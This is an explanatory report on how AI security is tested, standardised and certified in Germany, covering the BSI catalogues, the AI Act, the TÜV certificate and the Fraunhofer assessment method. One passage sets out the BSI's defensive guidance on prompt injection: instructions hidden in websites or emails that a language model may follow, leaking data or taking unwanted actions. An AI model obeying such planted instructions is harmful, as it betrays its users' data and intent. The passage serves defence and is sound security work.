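# AI security, testing and certification in Germany: the BSI, Fraunhofer IAIS and MISSION KI

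## Standards and certification: the terms, the bodies and the DIN/DKE roadmaps

Several institutions check artificial intelligence in Germany. A cybersecurity agency writes guidance, researchers write assessment methods, standards bodies organise the technical rules, private inspection companies sell tests and certificates, and a regulator enforces the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Germany built this system without a dedicated AI safety institute. The federal government announced one, the German AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI), only on 31 August 2026.

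| Body | What it is | Its part in checking AI |
|---|---|---|
| BSI (Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik) | Federal cybersecurity agency | Writes security guidance and catalogues of criteria for auditors |
| Fraunhofer IAIS | Applied research institute near Bonn | Wrote a catalogue for assessing AI applications |
| MISSION KI | Federal project | Wrote a voluntary quality standard |
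| DIN and DKE | National standards body, and its counterpart for electrical engineering and information technology | Organise German standards work and planned it in two roadmaps |
| TÜV companies | Private inspection companies | Test and certify products, and now AI systems |
| BNetzA (Bundesnetzagentur) | Federal Network Agency | Central authority for enforcing the AI Act |

The British Standards Institution shares the abbreviation BSI and also publishes on AI, but it is a different body.

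### The basic terms, on the example of a sliding door

German uses one word, *Sicherheit*, for both security and safety. Security means protecting a system from attack, while safety means preventing harm that the system causes with no attacker involved.

An automatic sliding door shows the difference between security and safety. In 2025 TÜV SÜD, an inspection company, named AI that adjusts such doors to save energy among the first uses for its new test mark. Suppose the AI decides from camera images when to open the door and how soon to close it. If someone breaks into the controller and opens the shop at night, that is a security failure. If the door closes on a man with a walking frame because the training images showed few people who move that slowly, that is a safety failure. The two can overlap, since an attacker who blinds the camera may also hurt somebody.

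A standard is a document in which manufacturers, users, researchers and others agree on requirements or a way of measuring. A standard for the door might limit how hard the moving panel may press against a person and specify how a laboratory measures that force. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

The maker can then show in several ways that the door meets the standard. In a self-assessment, the maker takes the measurements and signs a declaration. In an audit, an outside auditor compares the maker's records and practice with stated criteria and gives an opinion in an audit report. In a certification, a third party formally confirms that the door, or the process or company behind it, meets the stated requirements. Conformity assessment is the umbrella term for all such procedures.

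The meaning of a certificate depends largely on what the certifier examined. If it covers the maker's quality management, a shop owner learns that the company keeps records, trains its staff and follows up complaints, but little about whether this particular door stops in time.

Accreditation confirms that a testing body is competent, impartial and reliable, according to a June 2026 lobbying paper by the TÜV-Verband, the trade association of the inspection companies. In Germany, the Deutsche Akkreditierungsstelle, the national accreditation body, accredits testing bodies.

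### The AI Act and its German implementing law

The AI Act classifies AI mainly by what people use it for. *Prüfung und Zertifizierung von KI in der Praxis* (Weindauer and von Janowski, 2024) describes it as a law about applications, not the technology as such, with four risk classes plus general-purpose AI. The Act bans a few practices. High-risk systems may go on the market if their providers meet strict requirements on matters such as risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. Some other systems, such as chatbots, are subject only to transparency duties, and the Act adds very little for the many remaining systems.

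An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be, or be a safety component of, a product that EU product law already covers (Annex I of the Act), or its use may appear on a list that includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment (Annex III). Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, which amended the Act, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that merely optimises performance does not count. In an automatic door, for example, an AI system intended to detect a person in the doorway has a safety function, but one that only saves heating energy does not. Whether the detection system is high-risk still depends on the product law that applies to the door.

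Under the Act, providers assess their own systems for most Annex III uses. The main exception is biometric systems, which an outside body must assess unless the provider has applied harmonised standards in full.

Harmonised standards matter well beyond biometrics, because the Act's requirements are abstract. For example, a provider must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act contains no figure. A harmonised standard is a European standard, requested by the European Commission, that turns such duties into something an engineer can check. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the procedure. CEN and CENELEC, the European umbrella organisations to which DIN and DKE belong, publish the standard. The Commission then checks its content against the Act and, if they match, publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, providers that follow the standard benefit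 from a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start from the assumption that they have met the corresponding legal duties.

These standards came late, and the EU changed the law partly for that reason. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. In its second recital, the legislators justified the change by pointing to delays in preparing standards and in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment, which together had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Most duties for high-risk AI systems would otherwise have applied from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on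 Artificial Intelligence*.

Germany's implementing law, the KI-MIG, took effect two days after the Omnibus. Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026) records that the Bundestag adopted it on 11 June 2026 and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, consented on 10 July. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) describes its new role as market surveillance authority, single point of contact and point for complaints. Market surveillance means checking systems that are already on sale or in use, whereas certification takes place beforehand. The agency does not issue certificates under this law.

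The BNetzA shares supervision with other authorities. Under the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), the authorities that already oversee regulated products also supervise the AI in them, and BaFin, the financial supervisor, supervises most AI in regulated financial business. State authorities supervise the states' own public bodies. An independent chamber inside the BNetzA, made up of the agency's president and vice-presidents, handles sensitive uses such as law enforcement, migration and justice. A coordination centre at the agency is meant to ensure that all these authorities interpret the law consistently.

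The statute also determines who may authorise private testing bodies. For biometric high-risk systems, this will be the authority that Germany names under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. Until Germany names that authority, the BSI does this, which gives a cybersecurity agency best known for guidance a fairly direct role in certification. The Deutsche Akkreditierungsstelle assesses and monitors the testing bodies, and the BSI authorises them and notifies the European Commission. The authorisation takes effect only if neither the Commission nor another member state objects.

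### The two DIN/DKE roadmaps

German planning for AI standards predates the AI Act. The Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs commissioned the first *Deutsche Normungsroadmap Künstliche Intelligenz*, which DIN and DKE published in November 2020. Around 300 experts from companies, research, public bodies and civil society took part. They identified more than 70 standardization needs, where they thought a standard was missing or an existing one needed work, and condensed them into five main recommendations.

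Three of the five recommendations related to testing. The experts wanted a basic security standard for AI in every industry. They also wanted a practical first check of criticality, so that developers could find out early how much harm a system might do and how much scrutiny it therefore needed. Finally, they asked for a national programme called "Trusted AI" to develop reproducible, standardised test procedures. They reasoned that without agreed procedures, nobody can compare vendors' claims of robustness, and a certificate based on a private method is hard to recognise abroad. The other two recommendations concerned data models that let AI systems work together and the study of use cases.

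The second edition, also for the economics ministry, followed in December 2022. It was larger than the first, with more than 570 experts and 116 standardisation needs. The Commission had by then proposed the AI Act, so the experts could plan for a law whose outline they knew. The first recommendation was to develop, validate and standardise a certification programme for trustworthy AI that would work across industries. Others covered data quality, treating people as part of the system, AI in mobility, AI in energy and the environment, and medical systems that go on learning after approval. Such medical systems are hard to certify because a certificate describes a system as it was when tested, and further learning changes it.

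Progress on the needs listed in the roadmaps has been mixed. The criticality check became largely unnecessary once the AI Act set risk classes by law. The closest counterpart to the basic security standard is a European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, which was still a draft in 2026. Several projects, instead of one, took up the call for test procedures and a certification programme: Zertifizierte KI, in which Fraunhofer IAIS and DIN worked together, then MISSION KI, and most recently the joint programme of the TÜV companies. It is hard to tell how much of this the roadmaps caused. The Commission's request for standards would have started the European work anyway.

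### Standards that a computer can read

DIN and DKE have also been working on turning the text of standards into tests that a machine can run, through their Initiative Digitale Standards. The initiative set up an ad hoc group on AI testing in autumn 2024.

Heß (2024), in *Vorstellung der Ad-Hoc-Gruppe KI-Prüfung*, explained why AI needs such a group. Ordinary software follows rules that somebody wrote, but a machine-learning system works in an open environment and gives statistical answers. A tester therefore has to examine the data as well as the program, ask what kinds of error matter, and keep testing during operation. Heß also pointed to a 2019 paper on "Clever Hans" predictors, named after a horse that seemed to do sums but was watching its questioner. In the paper's best-known case, an image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photographs, so it would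 have passed a test that used more photographs from the same source.

Heß divided requirements into two groups. People have to check how an organisation works, how it runs its processes and where it gets its data. A machine could check measurable properties of a model or dataset, provided the standard exists in a suitable form, which DIN and DKE call a SMART standard ("Standard Machine Applicable Readable Transferable").

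DIN/DKE's *SMART Standards für skalierbare KI-Prüfung* (2024), the slides of a workshop held with MISSION KI that November, lay out the sequence. Applied to the door, it would go roughly as follows:

1. The standard contains a requirement as data, say a minimum share of people in the doorway that the AI must detect, together with a reference to the test algorithm, the tool and the test images.
2. A test platform loads the requirement and runs the test on the model.
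3. The platform compares the measured value with the required one.
4. The result goes into the maker's own declaration or to a certification body.

The platform repeats the test when the maker retrains the model. This is probably the main attraction, because testing every new version manually would cost too much. To protect trade secrets, Achim Meyer of MISSION KI proposed at the workshop that a neutral computing provider run the test, so that the maker would not have to give the model to the tester.

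The organisers acknowledged several obstacles. Someone has to find the relevant standards, and their requirements have to be unambiguous and measurable, which a phrase like "appropriate robustness" is not. Someone also has to supply tools and test data and keep the data safe. The automated results have to be combined with assessments that only people can make. DKE's speaker promised companies savings of 48 to 64 percent on the cost of applying standards, but that estimate covered machine-readable standards in general and assumed that a company already uses an advanced form of them. For AI testing, the group had a concept and a plan for a trial based on the MISSION KI standard, but had not yet chosen the industry or the AI system.

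### Where the European standards stand

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. A timeline from the Council of the EU shows the deadline moving to August 2026 under a new request. Normally, national members comment on a draft during an enquiry before it goes to a formal vote. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced in October 2025 that, as an exception, they would skip the vote if the enquiry went well and leave any comments for the next version of the standard. National experts would therefore lose a chance to correct the text before publication.

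The first big result is EN 18286, a quality management standard that CEN and CENELEC adopted on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. The catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* lists a formal vote closing on 11 June, so the standard seems to have gone through the longer procedure with a formal vote after all. The entry also labelled the standard "Not Harmonized". Adoption alone does not change that, because the presumption of conformity begins only when the Commission has finished its review and cited the standard in the Official Journal.

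Other standards are further behind. CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft prEN 18228, went out for enquiry in May 2026. The cybersecurity draft entered enquiry the same month, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the standard's planned publication date.

The order in which the standards are published affects what anyone can certify. Heß had sorted AI standards into three levels: the organisation, its processes, and the properties of the AI system itself. EN 18286 belongs to the first level. According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, it covers how an organisation that provides AI systems sets up and maintains quality management, primarily for high-risk systems and in any sector. A door manufacturer could comply fully with it and still have no agreed figure for how reliably the door's camera must detect a person.

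### The TÜV certificate

The TÜV companies, which many Germans know from regular car inspections, are separate firms descended from regional associations for technical inspection. Several already had their own AI seals. TÜV Saarland Solutions' *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025), for instance, requires full technical documentation, monitoring in operation, and an impact assessment that the provider reviews at planned intervals and after major changes.

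The joint programme became public on 7 September 2026. The TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI* said that pilots were under way and that companies could expect the certificate from the end of 2026. On 26 November, the association's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* declared the pilots complete and gave 2027 as the start of regular operation. Headlines about AI certification entering regular operation were therefore slightly premature. The pilot partners were the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege.

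What the companies certify is an AI system in a particular use. TÜV AI.Lab, which dates from 2023, developed the procedures, and the TÜV companies carry them out. Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, describes the three checks on offer:

- The AI Core Check covers basic quality and safety requirements for systems outside the high-risk category.
- AI Risk Coverage looks at the concrete risks of a use and at how the provider limits them, through documents and on-site inspection.
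- AI Assurance adds tests of selected properties of the system, such as how it copes with unexpected inputs.

*TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, published by manage it, reports that customers can choose each check separately and that the amount of evidence depends on the use and its risk. The Core Check would probably be enough for the energy-saving door. If the AI also has to keep the door from hitting people, a buyer would want the third check, because it is the only one that includes a test of the system's behaviour. The criteria are the TÜV companies' own and were not quite settled in November. According to Hesse, the final version still had to incorporate experience from the pilots.

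Critics of early certification have a point here. A provider who buys a certificate in 2027 is assessed against private criteria. If the harmonised standards later require different evidence or set different thresholds, the provider will have been certified against the wrong criteria and may have built the product around them. The certificate also brings no presumption of conformity, though a buyer who recognises the three-letter name on it could easily assume that it does. Some police uses of software fall under Annex III, for example, so a police department might pay for a certificate and then face a second assessment once the legal duties apply in December 2027.

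The TÜV companies answer that buyers need evidence now. In its September announcement, the TÜV-Verband argued that firms want solid proof to show to customers and business partners. TÜV AUSTRIA's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* made the same case that month for a separate programme, TRUSTIFAI. The TÜV-Verband also cites a survey of 1,009 people by the polling firm forsa, in which 73 percent called voluntary certificates and seals from independent bodies important. In the same survey, 55 percent trusted independent testing organisations most to check safety, while 6 percent trusted the manufacturers most. These arguments come from sellers, and because the survey asked the general public rather than purchasing departments, it shows goodwill towards the idea of a seal more than demand for this one.

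Still, the reply seems right for low-risk systems. The Act's high-risk requirements do not apply to them, so a shop owner who buys an energy-saving door has no harmonised standard to wait for, and an outside check is better than the maker's word. Any later standard is also likely to require much of what the early seals cover, such as documentation and monitoring. The objection is stronger for high-risk systems, especially for the tests in AI Assurance. A tester can measure how often the door's camera misses a person, but for now the TÜV companies decide for themselves how many misses are too many.

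## How the BSI advises on AI security and sets criteria for audits

The BSI publishes guidance on how developers and operators can make AI systems secure. It also publishes criteria catalogues, which list requirements that an auditor can check one by one, so that a company can show outsiders what it has done.

Part of this work takes place at the BSI's Saarbrücken branch, which dates from 2021 and is on the university campus. Kühn (2025) reported in *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben* that the branch had about 30 staff and two AI units, one working on the security of AI and the other on assessment methods and consumer protection.

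### The 2023 Guidelines for Secure AI System Development

The AI security guidelines with the widest international backing appeared on 27 November 2023, a few weeks after the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led their development with the US cybersecurity agency CISA. According to the NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, 21 other agencies and ministries cooperated, including the BSI, and agencies from a total of 18 countries endorsed the guidelines. Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic also contributed.

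The BSI endorsed and co-signed NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, but it did not lead the project. The British announcement used the phrase "endorse and co-seal" for what the partner agencies did. The BSI's signature created no duty for anyone in Germany. The guidelines are recommendations, and a disclaimer rules out liability for any harm from using them.

CISA (2023) stressed that the Guidelines apply to all types of AI system, not just frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In practice they cover anything that uses machine learning. The sliding door whose AI recognises people in camera images is within their scope, while a door with a simple motion sensor is not. The advice follows the life of a system through four stages:

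- **Secure design.** The provider works out who might attack the system and what damage would follow, asks whether the task needs AI at all, and limits what the AI can trigger. In the door, the image model might be able to open the panel during business hours but have no control over the night lock.
- **Secure development.** The provider checks its suppliers, keeps track of its models, data and prompts, and documents where the training data came from and where the system is likely to fail. It treats a model from outside as untrusted code.
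- **Secure deployment.** The provider protects the model against theft and tampering, prepares for incidents, and releases the system only after a security evaluation such as red teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers.
- **Secure operation and maintenance.** The provider monitors inputs and behaviour, treats major updates like new versions, and shares what it learns from incidents.

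The Guidelines place most of the responsibility on providers. The agencies reasoned that users typically cannot see enough of a system, or do not know enough, to evaluate its risks. If a provider cannot remove a risk, it should tell users what risk they are accepting.

An auditor could check directly whether developers have followed some of this advice. For example, the Guidelines recommend that developers share a cryptographic hash of each model file, which can be used to detect whether someone has altered the file. An auditor can see whether the hash exists. Much of the other advice is too vague for an auditor to decide whether a provider has followed it. The provider should carry out "appropriate and effective" security evaluation, but two competent auditors could disagree about whether a week of red teaming is enough.

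### Language models and bias

The BSI's general guidance on generative AI is for companies and public authorities considering using such models. The April 2024 version covered only large language models (BSI, 2024), and the BSI has since added image and video generators. The guidance describes opportunities, risks and countermeasures across a model's life cycle to raise basic awareness.

A more practical guide followed in November 2025. It covers what the BSI calls evasion attacks, which take place while a language model is in use, not during training. As The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* explains, an attacker hides instructions in ordinary content such as a website or an email, and the model may follow them when it processes that content. The model might then leak data or take unwanted actions.

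The BSI recommends several layers of protection because it knows of no single measure that reliably stops evasion attacks on language models. According to Paganini (2025), in *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*, the main measures for developers are to filter malicious content, limit the model to trusted sources, run it in an isolated environment, and require a person's approval before it acts. The BSI also advises organisations to train their staff and test their own systems with simulated attacks. The guidelines include a checklist of basic measures for developers.

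The BSI compiled the measures from public sources and verified that existing tools or software libraries already contain them, according to the Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026). This makes the guide useful to developers with short deadlines, but the measures' availability gives little indication of how many attacks they stop. The BSI did not claim that the guide was complete and expected its practical value to vary considerably from case to case.

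The BSI also works closely with its French counterpart, ANSSI. The two agencies have published recommendations on AI coding assistants and, in August 2025, six design principles for systems built around language models. The principles apply "zero trust", an approach to security in which no component is trusted merely because it is inside the system. Kühn concluded that blind trust in a model's output is dangerous and that fully autonomous operation without human oversight is not advisable. By late 2026 many companies were running AI agents with considerable autonomy, so this is probably the BSI advice that companies ignore most often.

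In a white paper of 24 July 2025, the BSI treated bias in AI partly as a security problem. Its examples include a biometric access control that may fail to recognise people of a certain ethnicity, and so wrongly lock them out or let them in, as datenschutz notizen's *BSI white paper on bias in artificial intelligence* reports. Locking out a legitimate user damages availability and letting in a stranger damages confidentiality, both classic goals of information security. An attacker who knows which faces the system confuses can also exploit those errors.

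The white paper describes eleven types of bias. Historical bias arises, for instance, when a system for selecting job applicants learns from data from years when the employer hired mostly men. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published white paper on bias*, the main advice is to make named people responsible for bias, keep looking for it throughout the system's life, and preferably correct the data or the training rather than adjust the results afterwards.

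The BSI also advises developers to measure bias. CADE's *Germany's cybersecurity agency warns of hidden dangers in biased AI systems* lists the suggested measures, including predictive parity and equalised odds. Predictive parity means that a positive result is equally likely to be correct for every group, while equalised odds means that the system makes each kind of error equally often in every group. If the groups differ in how often the thing being predicted occurs, an imperfect system generally cannot satisfy both. This makes the advice harder to follow, because someone has to choose between the measures, and that choice is at least partly ethical.

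### The G7 bill of materials for AI

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a piece of software. If researchers find a flaw in a component, a company can use these lists to look up which of its products contain that component. The BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (June 2025) set out the idea of such a list for AI. According to ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the BSI and its Italian counterpart ACN negotiated the minimum elements for an AI SBOM, and the G7's cybersecurity working group published them on 12 May 2026.

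An AI system needs a longer list than ordinary software because its behaviour depends on data and training as well as code. According to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the usual entries cover component names, hashes, licences and dependencies. The agencies' additions include the earlier models from which a model is derived, the origin and sensitivity of its datasets, and its protection against manipulated inputs. These additions supplement the ordinary SBOM, whose own minimum elements the BSI helped to update in July 2026.

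The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) emphasised that the elements are not mandatory and create no requirements or standards. An SBOM also contains no assessment of the components. It can show a door maker that its image model was derived from a model with a known weakness, but somebody still has to find out whether the weakness remains after further training.

### AIC4, the catalogue for AI cloud services

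The BSI says auditors need criteria, methods and tools designed for AI because they cannot simply apply existing IT standards to modern AI systems, which have a different structure. In 2019 it set up a centre of excellence to coordinate this work. An early result was the BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021).

AIC4 builds on an older BSI catalogue called C5, which contains minimum requirements for any cloud service. According to the industry association Bitkom (2026), C5 auditors follow ISAE 3000, an international standard for audits of things other than company accounts, or the German auditing standard IDW PS 860. A Type 1 report covers the design of the provider's controls on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. C5 is generally voluntary but legally required in some areas. For example, providers in digital healthcare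 in Germany need a Type 2 report (heise online, *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more*).

Suppose the door maker rents image recognition from a cloud provider to count the people who pass through its doors. Using the criteria explained in the BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, an AIC4 audit would go roughly as follows:

1. The cloud provider decides whether an audit makes sense. The BSI suggests asking whether machine learning could affect the security of the service, and whether customers need to know how the provider uses it.
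2. The provider puts the C5 requirements in place. C5 criterion OIS-06, for example, requires systematic risk management.
3. The provider adds what AIC4 requires for AI. Criterion SR-02 takes the risk management for granted and extends it to AI-specific attacks, such as attempts to extract training data from a model. DM-02 requires control over who has access to the data.
4. An auditor examines the provider's processes and controls and writes an audit report.
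5. The door maker requests both the C5 and the AIC4 report and decides whether the service is secure enough for its own use.

The criteria cover seven areas: the service's security and robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability and bias. They cover bias only where it affects information security, because the BSI has no mandate to comment on ethical questions. The audit also doesn't cover compliance with data protection law.

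The BSI says that using AIC4 is voluntary and that no procedure exists for certifying that a provider meets the criteria. The BSI does not select the auditors, take part in the audits, or receive or review the reports. It also says it is an open question how far anyone can audit robustness or explainability.

The AIC4 criteria for explainability and robustness leave many decisions to the provider. Under EX-01 and EX-02, the provider analyses how explainable its service needs to be and takes measures based on that analysis. For robustness, it has to examine what could go wrong, put safeguards in place, and disclose how far they protect the service. The auditor can confirm that the provider did all this, but AIC4 does not specify how robust the service must be.

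AIC4 is also becoming outdated. The BSI wrote it with methods such as random forests and deep neural networks in mind and did not focus on reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily to train leading language models. In the overview of its AI work, the BSI still promises to revise AIC4 regularly, but on its AIC4 page it says it has decided not to update the current version while international work on test criteria is still changing. AIC4 was built on the 2020 edition of C5, which C5:2026 has replaced, so auditors may have to work out for themselves how AIC4 fits with the new edition.

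### From training data to A5

The later catalogues cover particular subjects or sectors in more detail. heise online's *Data quality* reports that QUAIDAL, the catalogue on training data quality, defines ten criteria, such as representativeness and diversity, and links them to 143 metrics and methods. It is meant to make the AI Act's data requirements for high-risk systems concrete enough to work with. The BSI opened the draft to comments and put a first version online in machine-readable form, which fits DIN and DKE's plans for automated testing.

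For the door, checking representativeness would mean comparing the share of people with walking frames in the training images with their share among the people who use such doors. The maker might also give these images more weight, since a rare group can be represented in proportion and still supply too few examples to learn from.

In 2025 the BSI published one catalogue for AI in finance and another for generative AI in the federal administration. The finance catalogue contains almost 100 criteria in ten areas. According to d-fine's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, each criterion comes with requirements for the evaluation, suitable test methods, possible tools and references to existing rules. The administration catalogue is a non-binding guide that covers a system from development to decommissioning.

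In usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025), Nicole Trebel, a consultant at the security firm, pointed out that neither catalogue defines specific methods, thresholds or testing processes, so companies need considerable expertise to apply them. This seems to conflict with d-fine's account of the test methods, but the finance catalogue apparently suggests methods without prescribing them. Trebel's firm sells such expertise, but her observation is easy to accept, since a bank that tests its fraud detection by a recommended method must still decide for itself how many missed frauds are acceptable. Trebel also noted that the BSI regards meeting the criteria as only a "possible contribution" to compliance with the AI Act.

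The most ambitious catalogue is A5, short for AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture. According to usd's *A5* (2026), the BSI published a community draft in German in July 2026 and accepted comments until 31 August. It does not seem to have published a final version by early December. A5 is for everyone along the AI value chain, including those who develop, provide, operate or oversee a system, so its scope is much wider than that of AIC4, which covers cloud services. The draft criteria form a baseline module that is independent of any technology or application. The audit method follows C5 and ISAE 3000.

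A common baseline would spare auditors from starting afresh in every sector, and accounting firms already know the method. But criteria broad enough to cover a door, a chatbot and a credit model can hardly specify an error rate for any of them, so the difficult thresholds would have to come from later modules or other standards. usd already lists A5 among the frameworks it uses for assessments in its *AI Audit*. The criteria may still change, so a customer who buys such an assessment now has the same problem as the early buyers of a TÜV certificate.

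### What a customer can learn from an audit report

The BSI argues for audit reports because cloud customers cannot inspect a provider's training data or access controls, but an auditor can inspect them and report the findings. The reports are not necessarily public, so the BSI advises customers to request them at the outset and then regularly, for instance every year. Whether customers can judge a service's security from these reports depends on the auditor, the criteria and the customers themselves.

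The provider chooses and normally pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Professional rules reduce this risk. Bitkom counts ISAE 3000 among the established standards for independent, quality-assured audits, and an accounting firm that signs a careless opinion risks its reputation and possibly a lawsuit. The rules probably prevent dishonesty better than they prevent mistakes caused by a lack of knowledge. A firm that has checked access logs for twenty years may be unable to tell a good robustness test from a poor one. The BSI recommends qualifications for AIC4 auditors but does not check whether they have them, whereas in certification an accreditation body can assess the testers.

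AIC4 requires information on a service's performance and robustness but leaves the customer to decide whether the results are good enough. Even an excellent auditor can only apply the criteria as they stand. A provider could document that its image recognition struggles in low sun, describe its safeguards, and quite possibly meet AIC4. The report would be accurate, but the service would still be unsuitable for a west-facing door. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) argues for evaluating outcomes as well as process, which would help to identify such problems.

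A report can also go out of date quickly. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, argue that audits of documents at a single point in time cannot keep pace with AI agents, which behave differently from run to run and may be working in many places at once. Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models* is more optimistic, arguing that auditors can already examine AI effectively if they concentrate on the main risks. The two disagree partly because they consider different systems. Compact's article opens with an AI that decides on loans, a narrow task in which an auditor can compare decisions with past cases. An agent that writes and runs its own code is much harder to check. A Type 2 report helps somewhat because it covers a period, but that period is over by the time the customer reads the report, and the provider may have replaced the model since.

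Customers can also read too much into a report. KPMG, which sells audits, presents AIC4 as a way for cloud providers to demonstrate security in line with the AI Act. But AIC4 is not a harmonised standard, so a good report creates no presumption of conformity with the Act. Nor does the lack of a report show that a provider is less secure, because audits are expensive and a small provider without one may be as secure as a large competitor that could afford it.

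An audit report is very useful to a bank with its own security department, which can read the scope and exceptions, question the provider and run its own tests. The BSI expects all customers to analyse the reports in depth and bear any remaining risk. This is difficult to reconcile with the 2023 Guidelines, in which the BSI and its partners argued that providers should take responsibility because users generally cannot evaluate the risks. A door maker with forty employees may well read only the auditor's opinion on the first pages, and the shop owner who buys the door will probably never see the report.

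## How Fraunhofer and MISSION KI assess an AI application

Fraunhofer IAIS and the federal project MISSION KI each produced a method for assessing an AI application, meaning the complete system people use for a particular task, not only the model inside it. Both methods start from the application's purpose, whereas the BSI's AIC4 leaves customers to decide whether a cloud service is good enough for their purpose.

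### Why assessors examine the whole application

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), the English edition of the Fraunhofer catalogue, distinguishes a machine-learning model from the AI component and the AI application that contain it. The component consists of the model plus the steps that prepare its inputs and process its outputs. The application also includes the "embedding", the ordinary software and hardware that connect the component to its surroundings. In a self-driving car, software that checks the pedestrian detector's results for consistency belongs to the detection application, but software that plans the route does not.

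An application's performance depends on its embedding as well as its model. A mediocre detector may be acceptable if a second sensor catches the people it misses, but even an excellent detector is of little use if its warnings reach the brakes too late.

How an application is used also determines how well it has to work. Poretschkin and colleagues take an example from the first DIN/DKE roadmap, which used the BLEU score for machine translation. BLEU rates a machine translation from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a human one. The roadmap recommended a score of at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters, so a system that scores 40 on both would meet the recommendation only for the posts.

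Even with the right threshold, a score can miss serious errors. BLEU measures overlap with the human translation, so a machine-translated medical letter that is missing only the word "not" can still score well. Fairness measures can conflict, so the assessor has to choose both the measure and the threshold case by case.

### The Fraunhofer catalogue

The catalogue grew out of work in North Rhine-Westphalia, which set up KI.NRW, a platform that connects AI research with business, in 2019. In the same year, Fraunhofer IAIS published a white paper on six dimensions of trustworthiness, adapted from an EU expert group's guidelines. Fraunhofer IAIS (2021) turned these dimensions into a German-language catalogue of more than 160 pages, and the English edition followed in January 2023.

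The work continued in ZERTIFIZIERTE KI ("certified AI"), a KI.NRW project with the BSI as a partner. Fraunhofer IAIS (2024) mentions a joint working group of the institute and the BSI on designing trustworthy AI systems. The other project partners were DIN and the universities of Bonn, Cologne and Aachen, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *KI-Qualität made in NRW* (2026). The project closed on 7 December 2026 with a new edition that links the criteria to the AI Act. By then people had downloaded the catalogue more than 7,000 times, but this figure doesn't show how many assessments were completed.

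| Dimension | What the assessor examines |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Whether the application treats people unequally without good reason |
| Autonomy and control | How people and the AI divide the work, and whether users know enough to step in |
| Transparency | Whether users, experts and auditors can each follow what the application does |
| Reliability | Performance in normal cases, robustness, handling of errors and estimates of uncertainty |
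| Safety and security | Protection of people from malfunctions, and of the system from tampering and outages |
| Data protection | Protection of personal data and business secrets |

An assessment begins with a profile of the application and its intended use. In the protection needs analysis, the assessor then works out how much harm a failure in each dimension could do. Fairness, for example, would matter a great deal for an AI that helps a bank decide on loans, but hardly at all for one that inspects car bodies for dents.

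The next step is a risk analysis, which produces objectives that should be measurable if possible. The bank might aim to give equally creditworthy people the same chance of a loan. Criteria make the objective testable, for instance by limiting how far the rate of wrong refusals may differ between men and women. The developer then documents measures for the data, the AI component, the embedding and the running operation. The bank could add missing groups to the training data, have an employee review refusals, and recalculate the error rates every month.

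Finally, the developer has to argue that these measures achieve the objectives. The assessor judges this argument for each area of risk, sums up each dimension, and then looks across all six, because improving one can harm another. Poretschkin and colleagues give two examples. A deep neural network may recognise images better than a simpler method but be harder to trace, and a developer who publishes all of a model's settings to be transparent may help attackers. The developer has to discuss such conflicts in the documentation.

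### Trials of the catalogue

Fraunhofer IAIS had tried the catalogue in first pilot assessments with companies by the time the English edition appeared. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) gives a more detailed public account. The three researchers, based in Graz, applied the catalogue to RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam reads viewers' facial expressions and a film changes its plot accordingly. They found that the catalogue gave the assessment a clear structure but was cumbersome and slow to use. The emotion recognition software fell short of several requirements, and the researchers could not close the gaps they identified because its developers had abandoned it.

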